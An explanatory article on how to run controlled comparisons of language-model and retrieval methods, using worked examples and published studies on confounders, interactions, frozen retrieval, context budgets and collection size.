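# Controlled comparison of language-model methods: how to tell a method's gain from a difference in the pipeline

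## What does it take to credit a score difference to a method?

A controlled comparison of language-model methods is an experiment that runs two or more techniques under the same conditions, so that any difference between their scores must come from the techniques or from chance. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers keep proposing new training algorithms, prompt wordings and ways of finding documents for the model to read, all meant to get better answers from it. The usual evidence for a proposal is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If the new technique scores 58 and the older one scored 50, it is natural to report an improvement of 8 points.

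Crediting a score difference to a method can be misleading even when both scores are correct. Each score also depends on the data, software and settings used, and a team that builds a new method often changes much of this pipeline too.

### One question, from documents to score

Take the question "Which city is the birthplace of the author of *Frankenstein*?" and a system that looks things up before it answers. (A model that answers from memory skips the look-up stages, but everything from the prompt onwards applies to it too.)

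The system starts from a document collection, such as the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot that many question-answering experiments use. If the snapshot has no article on Mary Shelley, no later stage can supply one. Such gaps are common enough to affect scores. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that filling them changed scores more than switching between training algorithms did.

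The retriever searches the collection for documents relevant to the question and returns a ranked list called the candidate pool. Only the top few documents go to the next stage, because it has a context budget, a limit on the number of documents or tokens it can receive. A prompt template combines these documents with the question and adds instructions, such as a request for a short answer. The reader, a language model, then writes the answer from this prompt. If the method being tested is a way of training the reader, the pipeline also includes the training data and the base model, which is the model that training starts from.

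The reader generates text under decoding settings such as temperature (how often sampling departs from the most probable next token), top-p (how much of the improbable tail is excluded), the random seed and the maximum length. Suppose it writes, "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. She came from Somers Town, London." A program must then find the final answer in that response, a step called answer extraction. One program searches for the words "The answer is" and finds nothing. Another takes the last place name and gets "Somers Town, London". Answer normalisation then removes differences of case, punctuation and notation, which leaves "somers town london".

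Suppose the benchmark's reference answer is "london" and a model gives a correct response that includes "London" among other words. Under exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to a reference after normalisation, this response scores zero. A scorer that accepts any answer containing the reference would give it full marks. Exact match would also give full marks if the prompt had led the reader model to write only "London".

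A real experiment involves many choices. Zhao and colleagues compared four training algorithms using one codebase and one set of 9,000 training questions. By default, they started from the model Qwen3-8B, allowed it at most four searches per question and 4,096 tokens per response, sampled at temperature 0.6, and averaged exact match over four attempts. They used a common setup because earlier studies of the same algorithms had each used their own collection and configuration.

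The method is the one thing a comparison is meant to test, and the pipeline is everything else between the question and the score. A retriever, for example, is the method in a study of retrievers but part of the pipeline in a study of prompts. In a matched comparison, the methods share the same pipeline. A confounder is a pipeline difference that coincides with the change of method and affects the score. A poor document collection that both methods share may lower both scores, but it is not a confounder because it doesn't differ between them.

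Two pipelines share a part only if they use the same code and data for it, and parts with the same name can differ in both. BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they have in common with the query, has many versions that rank documents differently. Lin (2018) writes in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that "experiments compare implementations, not mathematical models".

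### A two-by-two example

Suppose a team develops a new method and, while building it, also switches to a more complete document collection and a stronger reader. The scores below for the four possible combinations are made up.

| | Old pipeline | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 56 |
| New method | 51 | 58 |

The team runs the new method in the new pipeline, takes the old method's score from an earlier paper, and publishes a gain of 58 − 50 = 8 points. Nobody has run the other two combinations, which would have shown that the new method adds 1 point in the old pipeline (51 − 50) and 2 points in the new one (58 − 56). Moving the old method to the new pipeline would have added 6 points (56 − 50).

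So is the method worth 1 or 2? Both, depending on where it runs. This is an interaction: the method's effect depends on the pipeline around it. To measure it, subtract the method's effect in the old pipeline from its effect in the new one:

(58 − 56) − (51 − 50) = 58 − 56 − 51 + 50 = 1

Comparing the pipeline change's gain under the new method (58 − 51 = 7) with its gain under the old one (56 − 50 = 6) gives the same 1-point difference. The published 8 points break down into 1 for the method in the old pipeline, 6 for the pipeline under the old method, and 1 that appears only when both change together. That last point can't be credited to either change alone, and any rule for dividing it is a convention. *Two-Level (2k) Factorial Designs*, a set of Purdue University course notes on this kind of experiment, averages each change's effect over the old and new versions of the other. This gives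 1.5 for the method and 6.5 for the pipeline, which again add up to 8. The formula in the notes also halves the interaction, from 1 to 0.5 here, so comparing interactions from different publications requires checking which convention each one uses.

An interaction of 1 point is a minor complication, but a large one changes what anyone can claim about the method. If the old method still scores 50 in the old pipeline and 56 in the new one, but the new method scores 55 and 54, the interaction is 54 − 56 − 55 + 50 = −7. The new method's average effect is still 1.5 points, but that average describes neither pipeline, because the method gains 5 points in the old one and loses 2 in the new one. An accurate report gives the effect for each pipeline separately. A single matched comparison, however careful, measures the effect in only one pipeline. Interactions are also harder to estimate precisely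 than simple differences. An interaction is calculated from four scores and a simple difference from two, so if the errors in the scores are independent and equally large, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

Interactions between components can be larger than the effect of any single component. Ferro and Silvello (2016), in *A General Linear Mixed Models Approach to Study System Component Effects*, measured some in document search. They ran all 400 combinations of five options for the stop list (the common words a system ignores), five for the stemmer (which reduces words to their stems) and sixteen ranking formulas. The stop-list and stemmer options each included "none". On one standard collection, the interaction between stop list and ranking formula had an estimated effect size (roughly the share of variation a factor explains) of 0.157, compared with 0.099 for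 the stop list alone, 0.054 for the ranking formula and 0.044 for the stemmer. Anyone who compared two ranking formulas with only one stop-list setting could therefore have reached a conclusion that failed under another. The stemmer showed no significant interaction with either of the other components, so a single matched comparison of stemmers would have been a fair guide to the other combinations.

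Few teams can run a full grid, especially when each cell requires training a model. But one extra run, with the old method in the new pipeline (the 56 in the table), is enough to separate a claimed gain of 8 into 2 from the method and 6 from everything else.

### Component, whole system, or deployment

Whether 8 is the wrong answer depends on the question. People use benchmark scores to answer at least three different questions, and each needs its own experimental design.

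Testing whether a component helps requires a matched comparison, preferably repeated in more than one pipeline. In the example, the component improves the score by 1 or 2 points.

When the question is whether one whole system is better than another, the collections, readers and prompts can differ, since they are part of what each side built. The 8-point difference is then a legitimate result, and the credit goes to the whole system. The test questions and the scoring still have to be the same. If the 6 pipeline points came from a better reader, users would get better answers, but a more forgiving scorer could add the same points without improving any answer. Public evaluation campaigns such as TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference), in which many groups run their search systems on shared test collections, are built for whole-system comparison. Their rankings can show which system won, but they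 may not show why, because, as Ferro and Silvello point out, the entries do not cover component combinations systematically and the descriptions often omit which components a group used.

Which system to deploy also depends on the buyer's own documents, typical questions, costs and response times, so a benchmark score alone isn't enough to decide. Someone who already has the new pipeline can ignore the 50 and the 51 and compare 56 with 58. If the new method doubles the cost of each answer, the extra 2 points may not be worth it.

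Trouble starts when a team runs the whole-system experiment and states the component conclusion.

### Search results that did not add up

Researchers in document search encountered this problem well before large language models. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) reviewed a decade of conference papers and found dozens of reported improvements but little evidence that search had improved. In a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues tabulated 108 papers from 1998 to 2008 and plotted each one's baseline and improved score by year. Scores on the standard search tasks showed no upward trend, though scores on one web-search task rose steadily. Even in 2008, many of the "improved" scores on old collections fell below the median TREC entry of a decade before. Terrier, a free search system released in 2005,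 scored 0.248 on one widely used collection and beat all but four of the results published on it since. Armstrong, Moffat and Webber also ran five public systems in seventeen configurations on nine collections from 1994 to 2005, compared the original entries against those fixed reference runs, and again found no overall improvement.

Many of the papers had made the right kind of matched comparison, testing a system before and after a change. Their gains could be real and still fail to accumulate, because the starting systems were weak. A technique that repairs a fault in a weak system has less effect, or none, on a strong system without that fault, and matching does not remove this interaction between the technique and the starting system.

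In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) tested the explanation by applying techniques for diversifying search results to 71 existing TREC runs of varying quality. A significant gain on a weak run was a poor predictor of a gain on a strong one, and some strong runs got worse. Testing a technique on several weak runs gave some reassurance that it would not badly damage a strong one, but did little to show whether it would improve it.

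They also thought that many readers had drawn too strong a conclusion from the original survey. Its best-known graphs compared short-query experiments with TREC records that mostly came from much longer queries. Among short-query experiments alone, more than one published result beat the record on every collection, and on some collections most did. So the claim that search had not improved for ten years is less well supported than many people believe. The evidence about weak baselines is stronger. In 2018, Lin found weak baselines in neural ranking papers too, including one whose reported gains mostly disappeared against a well-tuned older method.

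### One translation, two scores

A simpler confounder in machine translation was the scoring code. The field's standard measure, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences in a system's translation also occur in a human reference. A program must first split both texts into units, a step called tokenisation, and it can treat hyphens, punctuation and compounds in many ways. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored a single system's output under several common schemes. The same German-to-English translation scored 31.2 with a popular tokeniser that researchers apply themselves and 33.0 with the official scoring script.

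Across twelve language directions, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about 1 point, and Post notes that such gaps are often larger than the gains papers claim for a new method. No fixed correction would help, because the sign of the difference varies. From English to Russian, the researchers' tokeniser gave the higher score, 33.3 against 32.0. Even a careful reader could not reliably work out which scheme a paper had used. Post tried with seven influential papers and could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

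Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations itself, applies its own tokenisation, and prints a line recording the settings. Researchers were slow to adopt it. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that nearly 40% of those from the last two years compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers. Some of the papers that copied scores still did not use SacreBLEU. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reported discrepancies of up to 1.7 points across several earlier works, again because researchers had processed the references differently.

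Researchers sometimes copy a model's scores from another report because they cannot run the model themselves. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice in the technical reports that accompany new language models. When Meta's researchers introduced the first Llama model, they had to take the scores for PaLM and Chinchilla from those models' own reports, because neither model was public and Meta could not run them through its own evaluation code.

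## How is retrieval held fixed when the method comes after it?

Many methods apply only after retrieval. They re-rank the retrieved documents, reword the prompt, or train the reader model to make better use of the documents. An experimenter testing one of these methods wants retrieval to contribute nothing to the difference in scores. Experimenters usually ensure this by freezing retrieval, which means saving some part of it once and giving every method the saved version.

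How much of retrieval an experimenter can hold fixed depends on the method. A new prompt can run on saved passages, but an agent that writes its own search queries can't, because it will request documents that nobody saved.

### Four levels of freezing

Each row of this table freezes everything in the row above it and something more.

| What every method shares | What can still differ | What a score difference can reflect |
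|---|---|---|
| The document collection | Index, retriever, queries, choice of documents, reading | Everything from the search onwards |
| The index and retriever | Queries, number of searches, choice of documents, reading | How a method searches and what it does with the results |
| The candidate pool for each question | Which candidates reach the reader, their order, reading | Selection and ordering, if the reader and prompt are also the same |
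| The exact passages, in the same order and cut off at the same length | Prompt, reader, decoding settings | How well the reader uses the evidence |

An index is the searchable form of a collection, and the same collection can be indexed in many ways. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, ran a search agent on a fixed set of web documents. The agent answered 63.1% of the questions correctly when it searched whole documents and 65.7% when it searched overlapping passages. The same model ranked the text in both cases.

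Freezing more of the pipeline rules out more explanations for a score difference, but it also narrows what the experiment can measure. For example, a test on saved passages can't show whether a method would have searched well.

### A protocol for choosing documents

*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of freezing the candidate pool. Retrieval-augmented generation means answering from retrieved documents, and document assessment means having a model judge those documents before they reach the reader model. Recent systems make many extra model calls for this step, to repeat judgments or run several specialised assessors. The published systems also differ in retriever, answer prompt and number of documents, so it is hard to tell what the extra calls achieve.

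In the protocol, every method receives the same candidates for a question, in the same initial order. The method scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring few go to the reader, best first, with ties broken by the initial order. The reader, its prompt, the number of documents and the length at which each passage is cut off all stay the same. The assessor's scores and comments never enter the reader's prompt, where they could act as hints. The unfiltered baseline sends the first few documents in the initial order. A method can therefore change the answer only by changing which documents the reader gets or the order they appear in.

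The results below are for Mistral-7B, a small open model that did both the judging and the answering. It answered each of 237 questions using three documents. The questions came from CONFLICTS, a benchmark built from Google results that often disagree. An answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer or a reference answer contains it. N is the number of candidates.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Model calls per question | Calls if N = 10 |
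|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 56.1 | 1 | 1 |
| One relevance judgment per document | 63.7 | N + 1 | 11 |
| One quality judgment per document | 64.6 | N + 1 | 11 |
| Three quality judgments per document | 64.1 | 3N + 1 | 31 |
| Relevance plus added roles | 65.8 | 2N + 2 | 22 |
| Vote over three answers, unfiltered documents | 56.1 | 3 | 3 |

The added roles are an assessor that checks each document for consistency with the others and one that looks for conflicts among them.

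One relevance judgment per document gains 7.6 points over the unfiltered baseline. Adding the roles doubles the number of assessment calls and gains only another 2.1 points. That gain comes from 12 questions that the roles got right and the single judgment got wrong, against 7 that only the single judgment got right. On a second benchmark, RAMDocs, the roles scored slightly lower than the single judgment (18.6 against 19.2).

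The row with one quality judgment is included because going from one relevance judgment to three quality judgments changes several things at once. The instruction is different, the model samples its judgments at a temperature of 0.7 instead of always taking the most probable token, and the method averages three of them. A shared candidate pool does not control for these differences within the method. Lee and colleagues therefore ran versions that changed one factor at a time, and found that averaging three judgments was never reliably better than using one judgment with the same instruction.

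### Separating selection from order

Assessment changes both the set of documents and their order, so the 7.6 points could come from either. The control keeps the chosen documents but restores their initial order. With three documents on CONFLICTS, this raised the relevance method's score from 63.7 to 65.0. Choosing different documents therefore added 8.9 points (65.0 − 56.1), and sorting them by score removed 1.3 of them.

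The same control changed the interpretation of a result on NQ Open, a set of ordinary factual questions. With five documents in score order, one quality judgment scored 38.0 and one relevance judgment scored 33.8. With the documents in their initial order, the two scored 36.4 and 36.2, even though they had chosen different sets for about three quarters of the questions. The quality judgment's 4.2-point lead is real for the methods as run, but it came from the order in which the reader saw the documents rather than from a better choice of documents.

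The initial document order can favour one method in a comparison. In RAMDocs, as released, a correct document comes first in 476 of the 500 pools, which helps a baseline that takes documents from the top. Shuffling the pools lowered the unfiltered score by an average of 1.4 points across five models. The gain from relevance judgments changed only from 1.0 to 1.2 points, so the original order had little effect on this comparison, but the shuffled run was needed to show this.

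The number of documents matters more. This table gives the gain from one relevance judgment on CONFLICTS, in points:

| Documents sent to the reader | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +7.6 | +11.4 |
| 5 | −2.1 | +6.8 |
| 10 | +1.3 | +2.1 |

With ten documents, 233 of the 237 pools fit into the prompt whole, so there is almost nothing to select. The loss for Mistral-7B at five documents is small enough to be chance, and the average gain over all five models at that budget was 3.3 points. Still, someone who tested only Mistral-7B with five documents would have reported that assessment doesn't help, while someone who tested only three documents would have reported a large gain, even though both comparisons would have been matched. This is the interaction problem again, and the remedy is to repeat the comparison at several context budgets.

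Fixed candidate pools also exclude systems that search again after reading the first results, a limit Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Testing those systems requires fixing a shared index instead of the candidate pool and letting each method send its own queries to that index.

### A shared collection with missing documents

Zhao and colleagues worked at that level, running their four training algorithms for search agents on the same collection, the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot. They then checked the snapshot for the documents that three benchmarks (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) list as supporting evidence, and found 295,331 missing. For 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, the snapshot lacked evidence that the agent needed to find.

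They added the missing documents and trained every algorithm again. The scores are average exact match over five benchmarks.

| Training algorithm | Trained and tested on the repaired collection | Trained on the old, tested on the repaired | Trained and tested on the old collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 43.7 | 36.2 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 43.7 | 36.4 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 44.1 | 36.9 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 42.6 | 35.8 |

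Comparing the first two columns shows that training on the old collection lowers the agents' scores by 2 to 6 points on the same test with the same documents.

A missing document can damage training if the model answers the question correctly without it on some attempts but not others. All four algorithms have the model attempt each question eight times and reinforce the attempts that scored better than the rest, so there is no difference to learn from when every attempt fails. The model could often answer questions without evidence from memory. Of the 3,321 such questions, it got 1,697 right at least once under Search-R1, and 831 of those every time. The other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, had both right and wrong attempts, so the algorithm may have rewarded lucky guesses as though they were good searches.

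To test whether the missing documents caused the gap, Zhao and colleagues removed the affected questions from the training set and trained on each collection again. The gap shrank to between 0.2 and 1.0 points. Search-R1 now scored about 46 with either collection, compared with 43.7 when the unanswerable questions were included and 49.5 when both those questions and their documents were included. The old collection therefore seems to have lowered Search-R1's score both by producing misleading rewards and by leaving it fewer useful questions to learn from.

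The incomplete collection affected the comparison, even though it was not a confounder. The gap between the best and worst algorithms is 4.9 points on the repaired collection, but only 1.1 on the old one. Search-R1 drops from first place to third on the repaired collection, but it is only 0.7 points behind the leader, which is close to a tie. It is therefore safer to conclude that the old collection hid differences between the algorithms than that it favoured a particular one.

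The effect also varies widely across benchmarks. When the Search-R1 agent trained on the repaired collection was tested on the old one, its score on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 70.6 to 46.0. On Bamboogle, whose documents were not part of the repair, it rose from 47.0 to 49.0. An average over five benchmarks therefore depends partly on how many of them have evidence missing from the collection. Checking the collection for the annotated evidence before training takes little compute compared with training four agents twice.

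### Why live web search defeats matching

An incomplete Wikipedia snapshot at least stays the same from one run to the next. Many current agents search the live web, where even the top level of the table above can't be achieved. *DR Tulu* (2025) tested this directly by resending 100 agent-written queries to Google. The results differed noticeably even between two calls made at almost the same time, and differed more after a week.

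*LongSearchEval* (2026) also warns that pages may change, redirect, disappear or start blocking visitors before someone re-checks an agent's sources. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites earlier work in which many failures came from anti-scraping blocks and timeouts and had little to do with the model. If one method runs in March and the other in April, these changes and failures become confounders. Alternating runs of the two methods over the same period would remove most of the drift, but calls would still differ randomly and nobody could repeat the experiment later.

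However, saved results can make the task easier. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one trained model's scores on six benchmarks, first with a cached search service that returned highly relevant documents and then with a live one. The live score was the same on one benchmark and 1.4 to 8.2 points lower on the other five. The paper treats the two sets of results as consistent because the model did well on roughly the same benchmarks both times. This suggests that the model's relative strengths hold across the two services, but with only one model tested, it doesn't show that two competing methods would rank in the same order with both.

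### BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, turned part of it into a test with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so they first had to find the evidence. They gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. They dropped questions for which this failed or a page would not download, which left 1,005. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported each step and searching for replacements when they did not. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed.

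A collection of only evidence documents would be too easy to search, so the researchers added distractors. They had another model split each question into about seven simpler queries, searched Google for each query, and added the resulting pages. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question.

With the collection fixed, researchers could change the retriever without changing the agent. In 2025, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings instead of words. Researchers could not have attributed that 14-point difference to the retriever in a live test.

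Scores have risen a lot since. In November 2026, Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with three harnesses. A harness is the software that carries out the agent's searches and controls what text it gets back. All three used the same passage index, model settings, context budget and answer judge. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% with Tongyi DeepResearch, 91.5% with OpenResearcher and 94.9% with their own harness, CORE. The 6.8 points between the first two come from how each harness presents and manages what the agent reads. CORE also re-ranks the search results with another model, so its lead over OpenResearcher combines better ranking with better presentation.

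The 70.1% result from 2025 and the 94.9% result from 2026 used the same documents, but the model, retriever, harness and answer judge all changed. The difference between the two scores therefore can't be attributed to the model alone.

A score of almost 95% also leaves little room for a better method to score higher. Harder tests still use a fixed collection, but a larger one. CORE with GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% on BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which has 232 questions over 6 million articles, and 68.4% on a version of BrowseComp-Plus with 553 million documents. That version has only 57 questions, so each one changes the score by about 1.8 points.

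Collection size can change the result of a comparison. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding general web pages until the collection had 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the stronger retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The ranking of the retrievers did not change, as they concluded, but the stronger retriever's lead fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. They ran this check on only two agents, both with low scores, so it is hard to know how much the lead would shrink for a strong agent.

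The length of the retrieved text also matters, because the same truncation can hurt one model much more than another. In the main experiments, each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one document still contained the answer after truncation. Giving the agent a tool to open whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 10.4% to 11.7%, because Qwen3-32B rarely used the tool.

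Other recent evaluations have also moved to fixed collections where possible. *DRBench Pro* (2026) includes a setting in which every model searches a Wikipedia copy from July 2026, with the providers' own web search switched off. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses BrowseComp-Plus for models of up to 36 billion parameters. It uses the original BrowseComp for its largest model and the leading commercial ones, and warns that those scores are not strictly comparable because the harnesses differ.

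### Did the answer come from the documents?

Freezing the passages doesn't guarantee that the model uses them, because it may already know the answer, such as where Mary Shelley was born. To separate memory from reading, Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the same model the same questions under four conditions, with the decoding and scoring rules unchanged. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 artificial questions. Scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

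| Condition | What the reader receives | HotpotQA | Artificial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The question alone | 0.241 | 0.000 |
| Full context | All the passages, including irrelevant ones | 0.733 | 0.538 |
| Retrieved evidence | Three text chunks chosen by word matching | 0.590 | 0.975 |
| Oracle evidence | Only the passages annotated as evidence | 0.767 | 0.903 |

The no-evidence condition measures what the model can answer from memory or by guessing. The three main models scored 0.24 to 0.30 this way on HotpotQA, a large part of what they scored with documents. The oracle condition gives the reader the right passages and tests whether it can answer from them. Full context adds the problem of finding those passages in a long text, and retrieved evidence adds errors caused by passages the retriever missed.

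Xia combines the scores into the share of the possible benefit that the reader obtained:

(score in the condition − no-evidence score) / (oracle score − no-evidence score)

On HotpotQA, this ratio is (0.590 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241) = 0.66 for retrieved evidence and 0.94 for full context. (Xia averages over groups of similar questions and gets 0.64 and 0.91.) The retriever was leaving out passages that the reader could have used. On the artificial questions, by contrast, the model answered well from a few chunks but missed the evidence in a long text.

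The score with documents doesn't show how much the documents helped. Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with documents, but without them one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The documents added 0.50 to the first and 0.10 to the second. The improvement over no evidence isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how much improvement was possible. If two systems both improve by 0.30, but perfect evidence would have improved one by 0.40 and the other by 0.80, then the first obtained three quarters of the possible benefit and the second three eighths.

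The ratio isn't meaningful when a model scores no higher with oracle evidence than with none. This happened for each of the three main models in 9 or 10 of the 38 HotpotQA question groups, all made up of comparison questions. On its nine groups, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.698 both with oracle evidence and without any evidence. Xia excludes these groups from the ratio and also reports the ordinary scores for all questions.

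Retrieved chunks can score higher than oracle evidence, as they do on the artificial questions in the table (0.975 to 0.903). Annotators may leave out a neighbouring sentence or an alternative name that would have helped, and a retrieved chunk may include it.

The same two controls are informative for search agents. Vuong and colleagues found that Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B answered only 4.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without a search tool, against 80.1% with CORE, so memory explains very little of the higher score. For the oracle control, Chen and colleagues gave models all the annotated evidence. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% and Qwen3-32B 83.3%, a gap of 10 points. When both models had to search with the same strong retriever, they scored 35.4% and 10.4%, a gap of 25 points. GPT-4.1 averaged 8.7 searches per question and Qwen3-32B 0.9. Most of Qwen3-32B's deficit arose during search, so an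 experiment on frozen passages would have missed it.

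## How are retrieval methods compared fairly with each other?

An experimenter comparing retrieval methods can't save the passages in advance, because each method finds its own. The questions, the document collection, the reader, its prompt and the context budget still have to match. The budget is the hardest to match because retrieval methods can return different kinds of text.

### Why "top 10" is not a common unit

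Plain retrieval cuts documents into chunks and returns the chunks that best fit the question. In graph retrieval, often called GraphRAG, a language model first reads the collection and lists the entities in it (people, companies, places) and the relations between them. Software links these into a graph and groups the entities into communities, and the model writes a summary of each community. When a question arrives, the system looks up matching entities and returns them with their descriptions, relations and community summaries.

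*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2026) compared plain retrieval with graph retrieval under shared settings. Both used chunks of about 256 tokens, the same readers and the same embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Both also retrieved the "top 10", but this meant ten chunks for plain retrieval and ten entities with everything attached to them for graph retrieval. On MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark whose questions often need evidence from several documents, the reader received 3,631 tokens from plain retrieval and 9,770 from graph retrieval.

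To check whether length explained the results, Han and colleagues gave plain retrieval more chunks until its input was about as long as the graph method's. The table shows accuracy in percent with Llama-3.1-70B as the reader. A question is "unanswerable" if the right response is that the evidence is insufficient.

| Question type | Plain, 10 chunks | Plain, matched tokens | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
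| Inference | 94.85 | 95.96 | 92.03 |
| Comparison | 56.31 | 59.58 | 60.16 |
| Temporal | 25.73 | 43.74 | 49.06 |
| Unanswerable | 91.36 | 88.70 | 88.70 |
| Overall | 65.77 | 71.01 | 71.17 |

Graph retrieval's overall lead fell from 5.40 points to 0.16 once the lengths were matched, so almost all of it came from the amount of text. Han and colleagues reply that length does not explain everything, since graph retrieval still led on temporal questions by 49.06 to 43.74. They are right, although the extra chunks had cut that lead from 23 points to about 5. On inference questions, plain retrieval led by 3.9 points at matched length. The overall near-tie therefore depends on how many questions of each type the benchmark contains.

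Extra text doesn't always help. Plain retrieval did worse on unanswerable questions when it returned more chunks. On a meeting-summary task, plain retrieval with ten chunks scored 11.09 on a measure of word overlap, already ahead of graph retrieval's 9.61, and the longer input raised its score only to 11.34.

The result may also depend on the quality of the graph. The graph in the table was built by GPT-4o-mini. A graph built by the stronger GPT-4o scored 75.08, about four points above token-matched plain retrieval, but Han and colleagues gave no token count for it, so the reader may also have received more text. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, the GPT-4o graph did no better than the GPT-4o-mini graph (68.74 against 69.01).

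They matched the methods at the longer length, roughly 9,800 tokens. Someone whose reader model can take only 3,600 tokens needs a test with the graph's output cut to that length. As with document assessment, a result at one budget may not hold at another, so comparing the methods at several budgets gives better evidence than a single matched pair.

The context budget is also different from the total number of tokens a method uses. In *LiteRAG*, Coll Tejeda, García López and Barcelona-Pons (2026) ran fifteen retrieval configurations with the same answer-writing and embedding models. Total use still ranged from 2,291 to 6.4 million tokens per question, partly because some methods call a language model repeatedly while they search. The configuration that used the most tokens had the lowest quality score. Total tokens measure what a method costs to run, so a comparison should report them on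 a separate axis.

### The same comparison at different collection sizes

Even when both methods search the same collection, someone has to decide how large it should be. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested the effect of size with 511,959 documents from a fictional company, including wiki pages, emails and tickets. They made 28 versions of the collection, each containing all of the previous one. The smallest has 1,144 documents, including all the annotated evidence for the 500 questions and the most misleading documents. Larger versions add only background material.

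All the systems used the same reader, Qwen3.6-27B, and the same judging protocol. An answer's score is the share of expected facts it contains, or zero if the judge finds it does not agree with the reference answer. BM25 and dense retrieval (which ranks chunks by comparing embeddings) each sent the reader five chunks. The third system was an agent without an index, which listed folders, searched files for exact strings and opened the ones it selected, much as coding agents do.

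| Documents | Tokens (millions) | BM25 | File-searching agent | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 2,254 | 3.0 | 71.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 154.7 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 600.8 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

The agent led at the smallest collection size, and BM25 led by almost 20 points at the largest. Wang and colleagues estimate that BM25 overtakes the agent at roughly 10 million tokens. They ran the agent at only 8 of the 28 sizes, and BM25 was already 0.2 points ahead at 8.5 million tokens. The agent's lead at the smallest size is also uncertain, because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap there. Still, a team that tested only small collections could have recommended the agent, even though BM25 did better on the full collection.

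The choice of misleading documents could have affected the result. For most questions, Wang and colleagues took BM25's top ten documents from the full collection, plus ten that dense retrieval selected from BM25's top 200. A language model then kept those that covered the right subject but gave a wrong version, date or decision. For 90 questions, they also ran dense retrieval on the whole collection. On average, only 1.2 of the top ten documents were among the original dense candidates, so a different procedure would have produced a rather different set.

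However, the procedure can only affect results on the smaller versions. The misleading documents are the company's own files, so the full collection contains them whichever ones the researchers pick out. The selection doesn't change the gap at full size, but it might change the collection size at which the scores cross. The smallest version includes many documents that BM25 is likely to retrieve by mistake, which may have lowered BM25's scores there and made its decline at larger sizes look gentler.

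The limit of 80 model calls per question may also account for some of the final gap. The agent reached it on fewer than 7% of questions at sizes up to 42,587 documents, but on 31% at full size. The agent's accuracy also fell on questions it finished within the limit, so the limit can't explain the whole gap. A run with a higher limit would show how much it contributed.

Each system also answered each question only once. The confidence intervals account for which questions were chosen, but not for how much an agent's answers vary from one run to the next. The 0.2-point difference at 8.5 million tokens is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference, but a 20-point gap is unlikely to come from run-to-run variation.

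The agent's harness also made a large difference. On 150 of the questions at the smallest size, the agent scored 86.3 with the researchers' own harness, 82.3 with Pi-Agent and 43.9 with Codex. BM25 scored 82.1, so with a different harness the agent might have had no early lead over it.

BM25 benefits when questions use the same names and terms as the documents. When Wang and colleagues reworded about 150 questions, BM25 scored 63.9 at the smallest size and the agent scored 73.3. They tested rewording only at the two smallest sizes, so it is unclear where the two methods' curves would cross for people who don't know the company's vocabulary.

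Graph methods could not complete the comparison because building the graphs took too much computation. One stopped at 2,254 documents and another at 8,750. Wang and colleagues left the missing scores blank in their main results instead of counting them as zeros, since a zero would treat a system that could not be built as if it had answered wrongly.

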